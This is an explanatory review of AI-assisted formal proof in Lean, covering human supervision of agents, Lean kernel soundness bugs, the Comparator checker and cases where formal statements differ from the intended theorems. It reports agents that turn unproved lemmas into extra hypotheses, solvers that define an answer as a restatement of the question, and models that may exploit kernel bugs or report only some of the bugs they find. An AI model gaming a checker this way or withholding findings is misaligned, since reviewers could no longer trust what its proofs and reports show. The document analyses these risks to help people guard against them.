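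Working alongside the model also lets the person correct the goal early, before much depends on it. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization* describes an agent that formalised a long definition but missed a condition at the very end. The agent then repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem, unable to tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. Agents in this position tend to patch around a bad definition, and the patches accumulate. Human experts often rewrote the statement instead, then had everything that depended on it proved again.

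Sometimes the informal statement itself needs correcting. Patel and colleagues give a small example in which an author claims that if d divides n, then d ≤ n. Lea disproves it, because every number divides zero. The author adds the condition n ≥ 1, and the proof of the corrected version succeeds. In a final-check design, a literal translation of the original claim would have been faithful but false, and the author would have learned that it was false only after the system had tried and failed to prove it.

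A person who works with a co-pilot may also come to understand the theorem, which a final check doesn't require. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Students using LeanSide didn't immediately feel surer of a doubtful proof when the system declared it verified, but their confidence rose as they compared each translation with what they had meant. They could have become more confident without understanding the theorem better, and no study found so far tests whether people who work with a co-pilot understand a result better than people who only check its statement.

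### What user studies have measured

Collins and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment between May and August 2025. Seven people with at least basic Lean experience each formalised six problems and their proofs. They could use any AI tools for three of the problems and none for the other three. An answer counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right.

Access to AI raised the probability of a correct answer by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 10 to 50). It had no significant effect on time. The estimate was about 7 minutes longer with AI, but the interval ran from 44 minutes shorter to 57 minutes longer, which is too wide to show whether AI sped up the work or slowed it down.

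This is decent evidence that people formalise better with a model than alone. We can't tell from it whether they do better than a model that works alone and hands over its statement for a final check. Seven participants are also too few to show much about differences between people. The study predates the spread of coding agents, so most participants wrote much of the formalisation themselves and used AI for small completions or to find lemmas.

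No study found so far directly compares co-pilot designs with single final checks. Such a study would give two groups the same theorems, have one group work with an agent throughout, show the other only the finished statements, and count the misformalisations each group missed.

### How errors get through anyway

A person who works with a model for days may simply come to trust it. In the videos that Collins and colleagues examined, participants regularly rejected or deleted suggestions, which is fairly reassuring. But one participant, who had little experience with Lean or mathematics, relied heavily on AI, only occasionally edited the proof by hand, and solved only one problem correctly. A single case can't separate the effect of relying on AI from that of inexperience, but it suggests that people using a co-pilot still need to be able to judge its output.

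Other fields offer more direct evidence. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on decisions in tutoring, people who saw a wrong AI suggestion were more likely to choose wrongly than people who saw no suggestion. With most kinds of suggestion, experienced tutors resisted better than people recruited online. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with deliberately wrong formal statements, although it would be easy to set up.

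Another weakness is that the person who shaped the theorem statement usually also judges it. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) shows how this can fail. Ilin supervised AI agents for ten days while they formalised a new theorem about charged plasma in more than 10,000 lines of Lean. Ilin wrote no code, but sent 229 prompts and read the key definitions and theorem statements.

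The theorem was supposed to cover smooth functions, which can be differentiated any number of times. The Lean statement used the condition `ContDiff ℝ ⊤`, which in Mathlib means "analytic". That condition is stricter, so the theorem covered fewer functions than Ilin intended. Neither Ilin nor the agent noticed. When Ilin announced the result, Sébastien Gouëzel, a Mathlib maintainer, spotted the problem at once. Gouëzel had checked only that line, and wondered "how many others are there?"

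This case counts against the argument that repeated contact with a definition reveals its faults. Ilin worked with the definition for ten days and missed the error, while Gouëzel, an outsider, found it in one look. But Gouëzel also knew Mathlib far better, so it's unclear whether fresh eyes or expertise made the difference. A co-pilot user can ask an outside expert to read the finished statement, but the project then includes a final check.

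The same project shows how a statement can change while the proof is under way. When Ilin's agent met a difficult lemma, it tended to add the lemma to the theorem's assumptions instead of proving it. If the theorem is "A implies C" and the proof needs a hard lemma B, the agent proves "A and B together imply C". The code compiles and contains no `sorry`, but B remains unproved. An agent could even "prove" any theorem this way by assuming its conclusion.

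Within days the theorem had 42 assumptions. Ilin complained to the agent about "adding hypotheses that are actually lemmas to be proven" and wrote a standing instruction that an honest `sorry` is better than an unnecessary assumption. The final version has 12 assumptions, all with a clear physical meaning. The co-pilot design worked here because a person saw the theorem weakening and stopped it. A careful final reader would probably have noticed the 42 assumptions too, but only after the agents had built the rest of the work on them.

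Other agents have the same problem as Ilin's. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for long autonomous runs, lists "statement drift" among the typical ways such runs fail, and warns that one drifted statement can invalidate hours of later work. A person who approves a statement has therefore not approved later versions of it. Programs can detect that the text has changed, as Lea's do, but someone still has to decide whether the new version is acceptable.

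Finally, co-pilots take human time. Ilin estimates about 50 hours of active supervision for one theorem. In *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026), a mathematician and a Lean expert worked with an agent on and off for almost two weeks to formalise one paper. The agent introduced about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems of its own, and people had to read at least the definitions that the main theorem relied on. Lea's 28 short messages suggest that supervision time is falling, though that theorem was much easier to state.

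Many people may accept the drawback anyway. Collins and colleagues also surveyed people with experience of formalisation in late 2025. Of the 27 who gave a meaningful answer about how they wanted to work, 18 wanted to use AI but keep creative or strategic control, and four wanted never to use it.

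## What the machine's verdict depends on

Both designs assume that the proof assistant's verdict is right, which depends on more than the kernel's logic. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so compiling a file can run programs contained in that file. Anyone who accepts a stranger's proof because it compiles without errors is trusting that no such program tampered with Lean or the theorem statement. They are also trusting the kernel and the computer it runs on.

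Kernel bugs were a small worry when people wrote formal proofs by hand, because someone trying to write a correct proof is unlikely to hit one by accident. A language model may exploit these bugs if its training rewarded it whenever Lean accepted its output, since a proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a real one. Lean's developers have therefore tried to reduce what users have to trust.

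### Comparator

Their main tool is Comparator, which checks proofs from people or models that the user doesn't trust. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, wrote it for the AIMO competitions, in which language models compete at mathematics. Comparator's documentation describes two files. The Challenge file contains the theorem, usually with a `sorry` in place of the proof, and comes from the user or someone the user trusts. The Solution file contains the same theorem with a full proof and can come from anyone.

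Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that restricts what a program can change on the computer. It exports the results in a simpler format and then checks three things:

1. The theorem in the Solution file is the same as the one in the Challenge file, and so is every definition the statement uses.
2. The proof uses only axioms from a list the user has approved, normally Lean's three standard ones.
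3. The kernel accepts the Solution when Comparator runs it through again from scratch.

The first check catches a solver who redefines the natural numbers to make a hard theorem easy. The second catches a hidden `sorry`.

The documentation lists six assumptions behind these guarantees. In plain words:

- The user controls or trusts the Challenge file, everything it imports, and the project's build settings.
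- The user hasn't already compiled the Solution or any other suspicious file. A program inside it could have altered the Challenge file, and Comparator would then check the wrong theorem.
- The two helper programs that Comparator needs, one for the sandbox and one for the export, are installed.
- The sandbox works, and nothing in the Solution can break out of it.
- The kernel is correct. Users can also switch on nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, and then only one of the two has to be correct.
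- The user isn't running Comparator from an account with special privileges.

Trusting the sandbox also means trusting the operating system and the hardware. That is still a lot to trust, but much less than every program a model might have put in its proof.

Comparator also helps keep a theorem's statement from changing while an agent works on it. If a person approves the Challenge file and no agent can edit it, the agent can rewrite its own files any number of times without changing what it has to prove. But if the approved statement is a misformalisation, Comparator will require a proof of the wrong theorem.

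### When the solver supplies a definition

Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. A challenge might ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, leaving the solver to fill in "true" or "false" and prove the choice correct. In Lean, it could look like this:

```
def Answer : Prop := sorry         -- the solver fills this in
theorem challenge :                -- and then proves that
  RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer       -- the hypothesis holds exactly if Answer does
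  := sorry
```

A solver can cheat by defining `Answer` as `RiemannHypothesis`. The theorem then becomes the statement that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if it holds, which takes one line to prove. Comparator accepts the solution because the definition has the right name and type and the proof is valid.

The same trick works on any problem that begins "find all". For the congruence 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15), a solver could define the answer as "the set of all x for which 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15)" and have almost nothing left to prove. The person who set the problem wanted an explicit description, such as the numbers of the form 5n + 2. No general rule separates an explicit answer from a restatement of the question, so the documentation requires a further check, possibly by a person, of every definition the solver supplies.

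This extra check is a problem for final-check designs. If the person compares the statements before the solver starts, they have to come back at the end to read the answer.

### The bugs of July 2026

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug, which is a bug that can make Lean accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could use it to get a proof of any statement accepted, but only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. According to the release notes, an attacker who could run such a program already had cruder ways to get false proofs accepted. Comparator stopped this attack because it runs its final kernel check separately from the Solution's own programs.

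The bug that version 4.32.2 fixed six days later was more serious. As de Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's disproof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready within an hour.

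According to Lean's release notes for 4.32.2, Comparator did not stop the Collatz bug. Comparator kept the kernel separate from the Solution's programs, but this did not help because the mistake was in the kernel's own checking.

De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Some people proposed restricting the programming features the false proof relied on. De Moura thinks this is misguided, because an attacker can get around the rest of Lean anyway, and the kernel has to reject bad input by itself.

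Lean's release notes for 4.33.0, from August, list five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five affected people who used Comparator with only Lean's own kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped the developers search for mistakes with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. In September Selsam reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, found with OpenAI's internal models. According to Lean's release notes for 4.34.0, all three required deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to people who check untrusted proofs.

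Like Lean, Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz episode. People can probably find these bugs faster now. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Collatz fix, suggested that bugs in two different kernels surfaced so close together because models had become strong enough to find them.

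### What a second kernel adds

A second kernel helps less than a simple calculation suggests. If each of two kernels wrongly accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million. But the Collatz disproof also passed nanoda.

The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and a different bug in nanoda, which did not have the kernel bug. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's current version no longer had it, but the disproof passed a week-old version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

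Multiplying the two kernels' failure rates makes sense for accidental errors, because a proof that is wrong by accident is very unlikely to hit two unrelated bugs at once. But someone trying to fool both kernels can look for a bug in each and build one proof that exploits both. This is harder than fooling one kernel, and de Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as people keep both up to date. The protection comes from the extra effort an attacker needs, though, and AI is reducing that effort.

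Kernels can also share bugs, for at least three reasons:

- **Copied code.** Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, had the Collatz bug too, because its author had adapted that part from Lean's own kernel. Another kernel, described on Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* page, is a modified copy of nanoda. It correctly rejects all 49 bad proofs in the Arena's tests, but any undiscovered bug in the code it took from nanoda is probably still there.
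- **The same oversight.** One of the September bugs let a false proof through both Lean's kernel and nanoda, although different people had written them in different programming languages. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have this bug.
- **Shared software underneath.** Another September bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean programs run. It could not affect nanoda, which doesn't use that runtime.

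None of these kernels was the safest on every bug. An up-to-date Nanoda did better than lean4lean on the Collatz bug, while lean4lean apparently did better on one of the September bugs. This is a good argument for running several. Lean's June 2026 slides also argue that differing results from independent kernels expose bugs that neither kernel would catch alone. However, comparing results doesn't reveal a mistake that all the kernels share.

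A more ambitious approach is to prove that a kernel is correct. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean project aims to do this for Lean, but the proof doesn't yet cover the part of the logic where the Collatz bug was. De Moura expects that extending the proof to that part would have revealed the bug.

### Rerunning the check on Fermat's Last Theorem

A reader who doesn't want to trust someone else's check of a formal proof can rerun it. This is easy for small projects but hard for one like Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

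Dozens of Claude agents worked on the proof from 7 to 17 August 2026. They used Prove2Me, an online platform that stores theorem statements in a graph of their dependencies. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes suggested priorities but wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, reviewed one another's, and proved them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma. Before anyone tried to prove it, another agent found a counterexample by working out a case that the first had only argued about.

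Prove2Me marked the theorem "Proved" at 10 p.m. on 17 August, but the platform checks each theorem separately and takes the theorems it depends on as given. Such checks could miss a circular argument, in which A's proof uses B and B's proof uses A. Anthropic's team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single Lean project, which rules out circular arguments. They also ran the entire proof through Comparator, which replayed it in Lean's kernel, and through nanoda, and both accepted it. They modified nanoda slightly to make it fast enough and published the changes, which they say don't affect its rules for accepting proofs.

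The agents proved several famous theorems, such as Ribet's, only in the special cases that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed. This doesn't weaken the final result, because its statement doesn't mention those theorems. But someone who reused "Ribet's theorem" from the project without reading its statement could mistake it for the general theorem, and the project's documentation warns against citing these versions that way.

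Anthropic then asked Buzzard to look at the proof. Buzzard recalls on the Xena blog that the first step was to put the code in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete files. Buzzard's computer then ran out of memory almost at once. Buzzard told Anthropic that it was impossible to make any claims about the proof without seeing it compile. The company provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

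By Claude's own account, which Anthropic published, building the project from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine of about this size, or about 560 core-hours if all 96 cores are busy. An eight-core desktop would need around three days, and few have enough memory. So most people who believe that Lean has checked this proof are relying on Anthropic's word and Buzzard's, and Buzzard used a machine that Anthropic supplied. One advantage of a formal proof is supposed to be that nobody needs this kind of trust, although needing it here is hardly a reason to doubt the proof.

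Keeping the proof up to date is also hard. Moving it from Lean 4.30, which predates the July bug fixes, to 4.33, which includes them, changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of those needed individual repairs. The project would have to move again, to 4.34, to get the September fixes. An external kernel like nanoda partly avoids this problem because it works on the exported proof. In principle, people can run an updated nanoda on an old export without repairing the source files.

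Sometimes nobody has rerun the check, even when doing so is feasible. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code. More than a month later, Buzzard wrote that people had not yet systematically tested this code, though he had no reason to think it would fail.

### Hales on Lean's reliability

Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture and led its formalisation, is fairly reassuring about Lean's logical foundations. He points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses. The paper also shows how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory, given extra assumptions about very large sets. Mathematicians who trust set theory therefore have little reason to distrust the theory behind Lean.

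Hales worries more about the software. Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese news article about Hales's post, describes 2026 as "the summer of Lean soundness bugs". It reports that Hales sees great potential in AI-written formal proofs but doubts whether mathematicians can still judge the whole chain of verification once AI also helps check and repair the proof assistant. AI systems have already searched Lean's kernel for bugs, and it is unclear how anyone would show that they left no hidden flaw or back door.

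An AI could leave a flaw in Lean without sabotaging anything. It could find ten bugs and report nine, and the developers would see only those nine. Lean's developers also depend heavily on OpenAI to find bugs. Its models found all three September bugs, and the company publishes AI-written proofs that Lean has to check. Independent kernels give some protection, because a hidden flaw in one would be of little use without a matching flaw in the others. They would protect less if the same AI had searched all of them for bugs.

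*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a 2026 post, describes a bet on how likely a false proof is to fool everyone. According to the post, anyone who reviewed Kumar's Collatz disproof could see that it was a cheat, and so could Claude. The post predicts that within a year a false proof of this kind will survive scrutiny by both people and AI, but the other party to the bet disagrees.

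The Collatz disproof was also easy to catch, because a sudden refutation of a famous conjecture makes people suspicious. A false proof of a dull lemma in millions of lines that nobody reads would attract much less attention.

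## How a formal statement can differ from the theorem that was meant

Even with a flawless kernel, a person would still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, and the two can differ in ways that are easy to overlook.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five benchmarks, which are collections of formal statements that developers use to test their provers. They sorted the mistranslations into four groups. A statement may have missing or extra conditions, get the logic wrong, use the wrong kind of number or library definition, or mean something unintended because of one of Lean's conventions for arithmetic.

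The most useful question for a checker is whether the intended theorem follows from the formal statement. If it does, any difference between them is harmless, but otherwise Lean can accept a correct proof of the formal statement while the intended theorem remains unproved.

### Common faults and small examples

Leaving out a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger than intended. One contest problem is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in the plane is coloured red, there are at least 1991 red points. An early formal version omitted the condition that the points be distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is only one red point, so the statement was false. It also counted each point as the midpoint of itself and itself, which adds red points and makes the bound easier to reach.

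A missing hypothesis can also be harmless. The audit's leading example is a textbook exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional vector space V. The exercise asks for a subspace U that shares only 0 with the null space of T and whose image under T is the whole range of T. The formal version drops "finite-dimensional" but is still true. With the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, every subspace of any vector space has a complement, and any complement of the null space can serve as U. The exercise therefore follows from the formal statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who were looking for faults, mistakenly call the dropped condition essential.

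Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at 0 and 2 − 3 = 0. One benchmark problem gives the formula P = t² − 12t + 180 for days 1 to 6 and asks on which day P is 160. The answer is day 2. Slightly simplified, the formal version was:

```
theorem day (t : ℕ) (ht : 1 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 6) :   -- for t from 1 to 6,
    t^2 - 12*t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2           -- P is 160 exactly if t is 2
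```

In this range 12t is larger than t², so Lean computes t² − 12t as 0, and P is 180 every day. The statement is false, even though it looks just like the problem.

Another problem compares the set M of all numbers a² + 1 with the set N of all numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also the number 1. In Lean's natural numbers, b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so N no longer contains 1 or 2. M then contains everything in N and also the number 2.

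In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0. On paper no number x satisfies 1/x = 0, but in Lean x = 0 does, so a problem asking for such a number would have a one-line solution. Division of natural numbers also drops the remainder. The smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9 is 5, but one formal version used natural-number division, which makes the answer 9, because 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9. These conventions are deliberate and make Lean easier to use. Experts know them, but someone who knows only the mathematics will probably miss them.

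A domain that is too narrow can make a wrong answer provable. The integers with x² = 9 are 3 and −3, but if x is a natural number, Lean can prove that x² = 9 exactly when x = 3. Ilin's plasma theorem had a subtler version of this fault because it covered analytic functions instead of all smooth ones.

A domain that is too wide can be worse. One problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides a_n. The formal version also lets n be 0. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so for n = 0 the hypothesis becomes 0 = 1. No sequence satisfies that, so the formal statement is vacuous, meaning it holds only because anything follows from an impossible hypothesis.

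Zero caused a similar problem in the formal version of an Olympiad-level problem about an endlessly repeating word made of the letters a and b. In the problem, N is the word's shortest period, which the formal version expressed as "no number below N is a period". But shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period and the hypothesis can never hold. A model derived a contradiction from the hypotheses and so proved the theorem without doing any combinatorics. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, since it was valid for the statement as written. The fix is to require only that no number strictly between 0 and N is a period.

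The formal statement may also be true but weaker than the intended theorem. One algebra exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is one whose size is the largest power of p dividing 312, and "normal" is a symmetry condition.) The formal version allows p to be any number, including 1. The subgroup containing only the identity then satisfies the statement, because it is always normal, and the proof becomes trivial. The formal version of a 1983 Olympiad problem keeps the inequality but omits the question of when the two sides are equal.

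Formal statements of research problems can also differ from what was meant. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, resolved Erdős Problem 124 by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle's trivial proof appeared.

Repeated failure to prove a statement can be a sign that it is false, but it means little if the prover is weak. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 unprovable benchmark statements, corrected them by hand, and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but they also failed on most of the corrected versions, with one solving 3 and the other 2. Both provers were small models, and failure by a current model would be more informative.

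### How much there is to read

These examples fit on a few lines. In a research theorem, the fault can be in any definition the statement relies on, so how much a reviewer must read depends mostly on how many of those definitions are already in Mathlib.

A result from October 2026 about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are spread out, has a formal statement that is relatively easy to check against the intended theorem. In a 199-page paper, an OpenAI model proved that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement takes only nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so there is "little room for rigging".

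The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. It lists the building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no general family. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof. According to Buzzard's post on Xena, the file with the formal statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. At a minute per line, reading them would take more than two working weeks. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

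Buzzard thinks by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The theorem claims that every finite simple group is on the list. If a slip had turned the definition of one sporadic group into that of another group, the real one would be missing, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist. This is a good argument, but it only rules out errors that leave groups off the list. If an entry covered more groups than it should, the theorem would become easier to prove, and in the extreme case trivial.

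The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, has a proposed formal statement but no proof, so it lacks the reassurance a proof would give. The statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib does not yet define some of the concepts involved, such as the cycle class map. An error in any of those lines could lead a future prover to settle the wrong question. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in a line or two because Mathlib already defines whole numbers and powers.

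Reading everything once may not be enough either. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that a formal statement can change meaning when the library revises a definition used in the statement, even if nobody edits the statement.

### When the Lean code leaves out the main theorem

Before judging a formal statement, the person has to find the right one. OpenAI's 722 papers from October 2026, which cover 372 open problems, show why this matters. The announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions formalisations of "many of the proofs" and promises more. Four days later, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% came with "a complete Lean certificate", but warned that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original propositions.

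Buzzard reported on Xena in November that for around 38 of 290 theorems, or 13%, the Lean code OpenAI published alongside the papers does not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. He stresses that OpenAI never claimed it did. His impression is that some of the formalisations were incomplete when OpenAI decided to go ahead with the release.

Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture with no restriction on dimension, residue field or characteristic. The conjecture, in commutative algebra, had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the paper's Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this "already an impressive achievement", but it is not the conjecture. Someone who knew only that the paper's Lean code compiled could easily believe that Lean had checked the whole result.

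The formal statement correctly translates the corollary, but the paper's main theorem is missing from the code. A person doing the final check will find this if they start with the main theorem and look for it in the code. If they start with the code instead, they will find the matching corollary in the paper and may stop there.

The Lean code is still worth having. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. Three papers are too few to prove much, but a kernel check catches this kind of mistake, which a tired referee can miss.

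### The Navier–Stokes problem with a force

A formal statement can match the official problem and still disappoint the people who care about it. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, worth a million dollars, is to determine whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Charles Fefferman's official description, written in 2000, gives four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one settles the problem. Under A and B, the motion always stays smooth. Under C and D, it can break down, and an external force is allowed to act on the fluid.

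In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth force, develops a singularity while its energy stays finite. The company's agents found the proof in about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying it in Lean.

Most experts, however, had been thinking about fluids without an external force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who accepts that the prize problem is settled but says that "the most important problem is unsolved". Later in September, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. In Silvestre's view, this essentially confirmed that the version with a force is a different problem from the one mathematicians wanted to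 solve.

Not everyone is disappointed. Diego Córdoba, who developed the proof's strategy with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, told Howlett that including an external force "makes complete sense" because all known fluids are under one. Quanta Magazine reported that Fefferman was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

Howlett describes the force as a loophole that the language model found and exploited. OpenAI's account suggests that people were at least as responsible for its use, because the company's staff gave all four official statements, including the two that allow a force, to separate groups of agents.

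This dispute is about the choice of problem, not its translation into Lean. Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures contains its own Lean version of the official problem. *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* ties the conditions on the force to the numbered conditions in Fefferman's text, which gives a person something independent to compare with. But even the most careful comparison with statement C would not reveal that many experts cared more about another question, because a person has to know the field to see that. A co-pilot design lets an expert object to the choice of problem early on, though in this case OpenAI's staff chose C and D knowingly.

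### When Lean checks a different argument

The second Navier–Stokes dispute is about the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of that proof with the Lean version and found that the two use different arguments.

They first illustrate this with a toy example. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this fact, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model instead returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which established the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

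This is to be expected from the usual procedure, in which a model uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. The procedure doesn't reward staying close to the written proof, and if that proof contains an error, the model has to depart from it to get the code accepted.

In OpenAI's written proof, Lemma 8.6 bounds the first m derivatives of one function by the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest lemma in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5 derivatives for the same conclusion. Both proofs need an infinite sum to converge. The written proof uses terms that shrink like 1/|k|³, while the Lean proof uses the extra derivative to make them shrink like 1/|k|⁴.

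The other example is a bound involving the fluid's pressure, used to show that two solutions must be identical. The Lean version has a different formula and derivation. The written proof cites a known theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operators, probably because proving the cited theorem in Lean would have been more work. GPT-6 Astra described each discrepancy within about three and a half minutes when asked about the passage. Bastounis and colleagues called confirming them by hand "delicate and highly time consuming".

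Neither discrepancy casts doubt on the formal theorem because, as in Le Duc and Liberti's protocol, the kernel's result doesn't depend on the written proof. A weaker lemma is enough if the next step needs nothing stronger. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

Someone who uses the bound with m + 4 derivatives from the written proof can't cite the corresponding Lean lemma as support. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness, which is fair for the theorem but too strong for the written proof.

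Bastounis and colleagues also go too far when they write that the process may offer "no confidence" in the written argument. It offers no guarantee, but a Lean proof that follows roughly the same route, with somewhat different lemmas, is evidence that the route works and that mistakes in the text can be repaired. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the two proofs agree overall, and two examples aren't enough to show this.

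OpenAI does not seem to have replied to the paper, but its defence might depend on the meaning of "results". Bastounis and colleagues quote the company's description of its repository as containing formalisations of "the results presented in" the written proof. That description is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but not if it includes every numbered lemma.

One remedy would be to publish a model's English translation of the Lean proof instead. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody would then have to check the translation. This is true, but the translation would at least start from a valid argument, and readers could use the code to correct it.

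### Is faithful translation harder than any computation?

The same paper makes a much more sweeping claim, that faithful translation into Lean is "harder than any computational problem". Computational problems include the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve it for all programs.

The argument uses an imaginary textbook. Its author lists all polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on that have integer coefficients and the variables n, x₁, …, x_k. The author then picks a number e and makes two definitions:

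- n_e is the least natural number n for which p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k.
- r_e = 1/(n_e + 1).

The author remarks that, obviously, (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n_e, the least n for which the polynomial has no solution, exists. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, n_e doesn't exist, because every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. Bastounis and colleagues require a trustworthy translator to translate the remark if n_e exists, and otherwise to answer that the remark cannot be translated.

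No program can do this for every e. For a fixed n, a program can try all values of x₁, …, x_k in turn, but if there is no solution it will search forever. The negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem means that no other method always works either. Given a device that could decide, for any n, whether a solution exists, a program could use the device to check n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It would find n_e if n_e exists, but would search forever if it doesn't. Bastounis and colleagues prove that for k ≥ 9 no program can avoid this, even with a device that solves the halting problem. They also build harder versions by adding alternations of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of n_e. Each added alternation needs a more powerful device, and no finite level of this hierarchy of devices is enough for all the versions together.

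The mathematics seems right, but the slogan is broader than the theorem. It can't be literally true, because the translator's task is itself a computational problem and can't be harder than itself. The paper's appendix explains that "any computational problem" means any problem at a finite level of the hierarchy.

The step from the theorem to translation is more doubtful. Readers would agree on what the remark means, although Bastounis and colleagues call it ambiguous. It assumes that n_e exists. A translator can make this assumption explicit without knowing whether it is true, by writing "n_e exists, and (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1". This is a valid Lean statement, true if n_e exists and false if it doesn't. Whether n_e exists is then left to whoever tries to prove the statement, and mathematicians normally deal with hard questions at that stage. The theorem applies only because Bastounis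 and colleagues want the translator to refuse whenever the text rests on a false assumption, which requires judging whether the text is true as well as translating it.

Even on their definition, this is a worst-case result. It rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every e. It doesn't show that any particular case is hard, and a person can work out the answer for x₁ + x₂ − n in one line. Similarly, programmers often see that a particular loop will end, although nobody can solve the halting problem in general. The theorem is also consistent with a translator that never makes a mistake but sometimes answers "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy system would sometimes have to give that answer.

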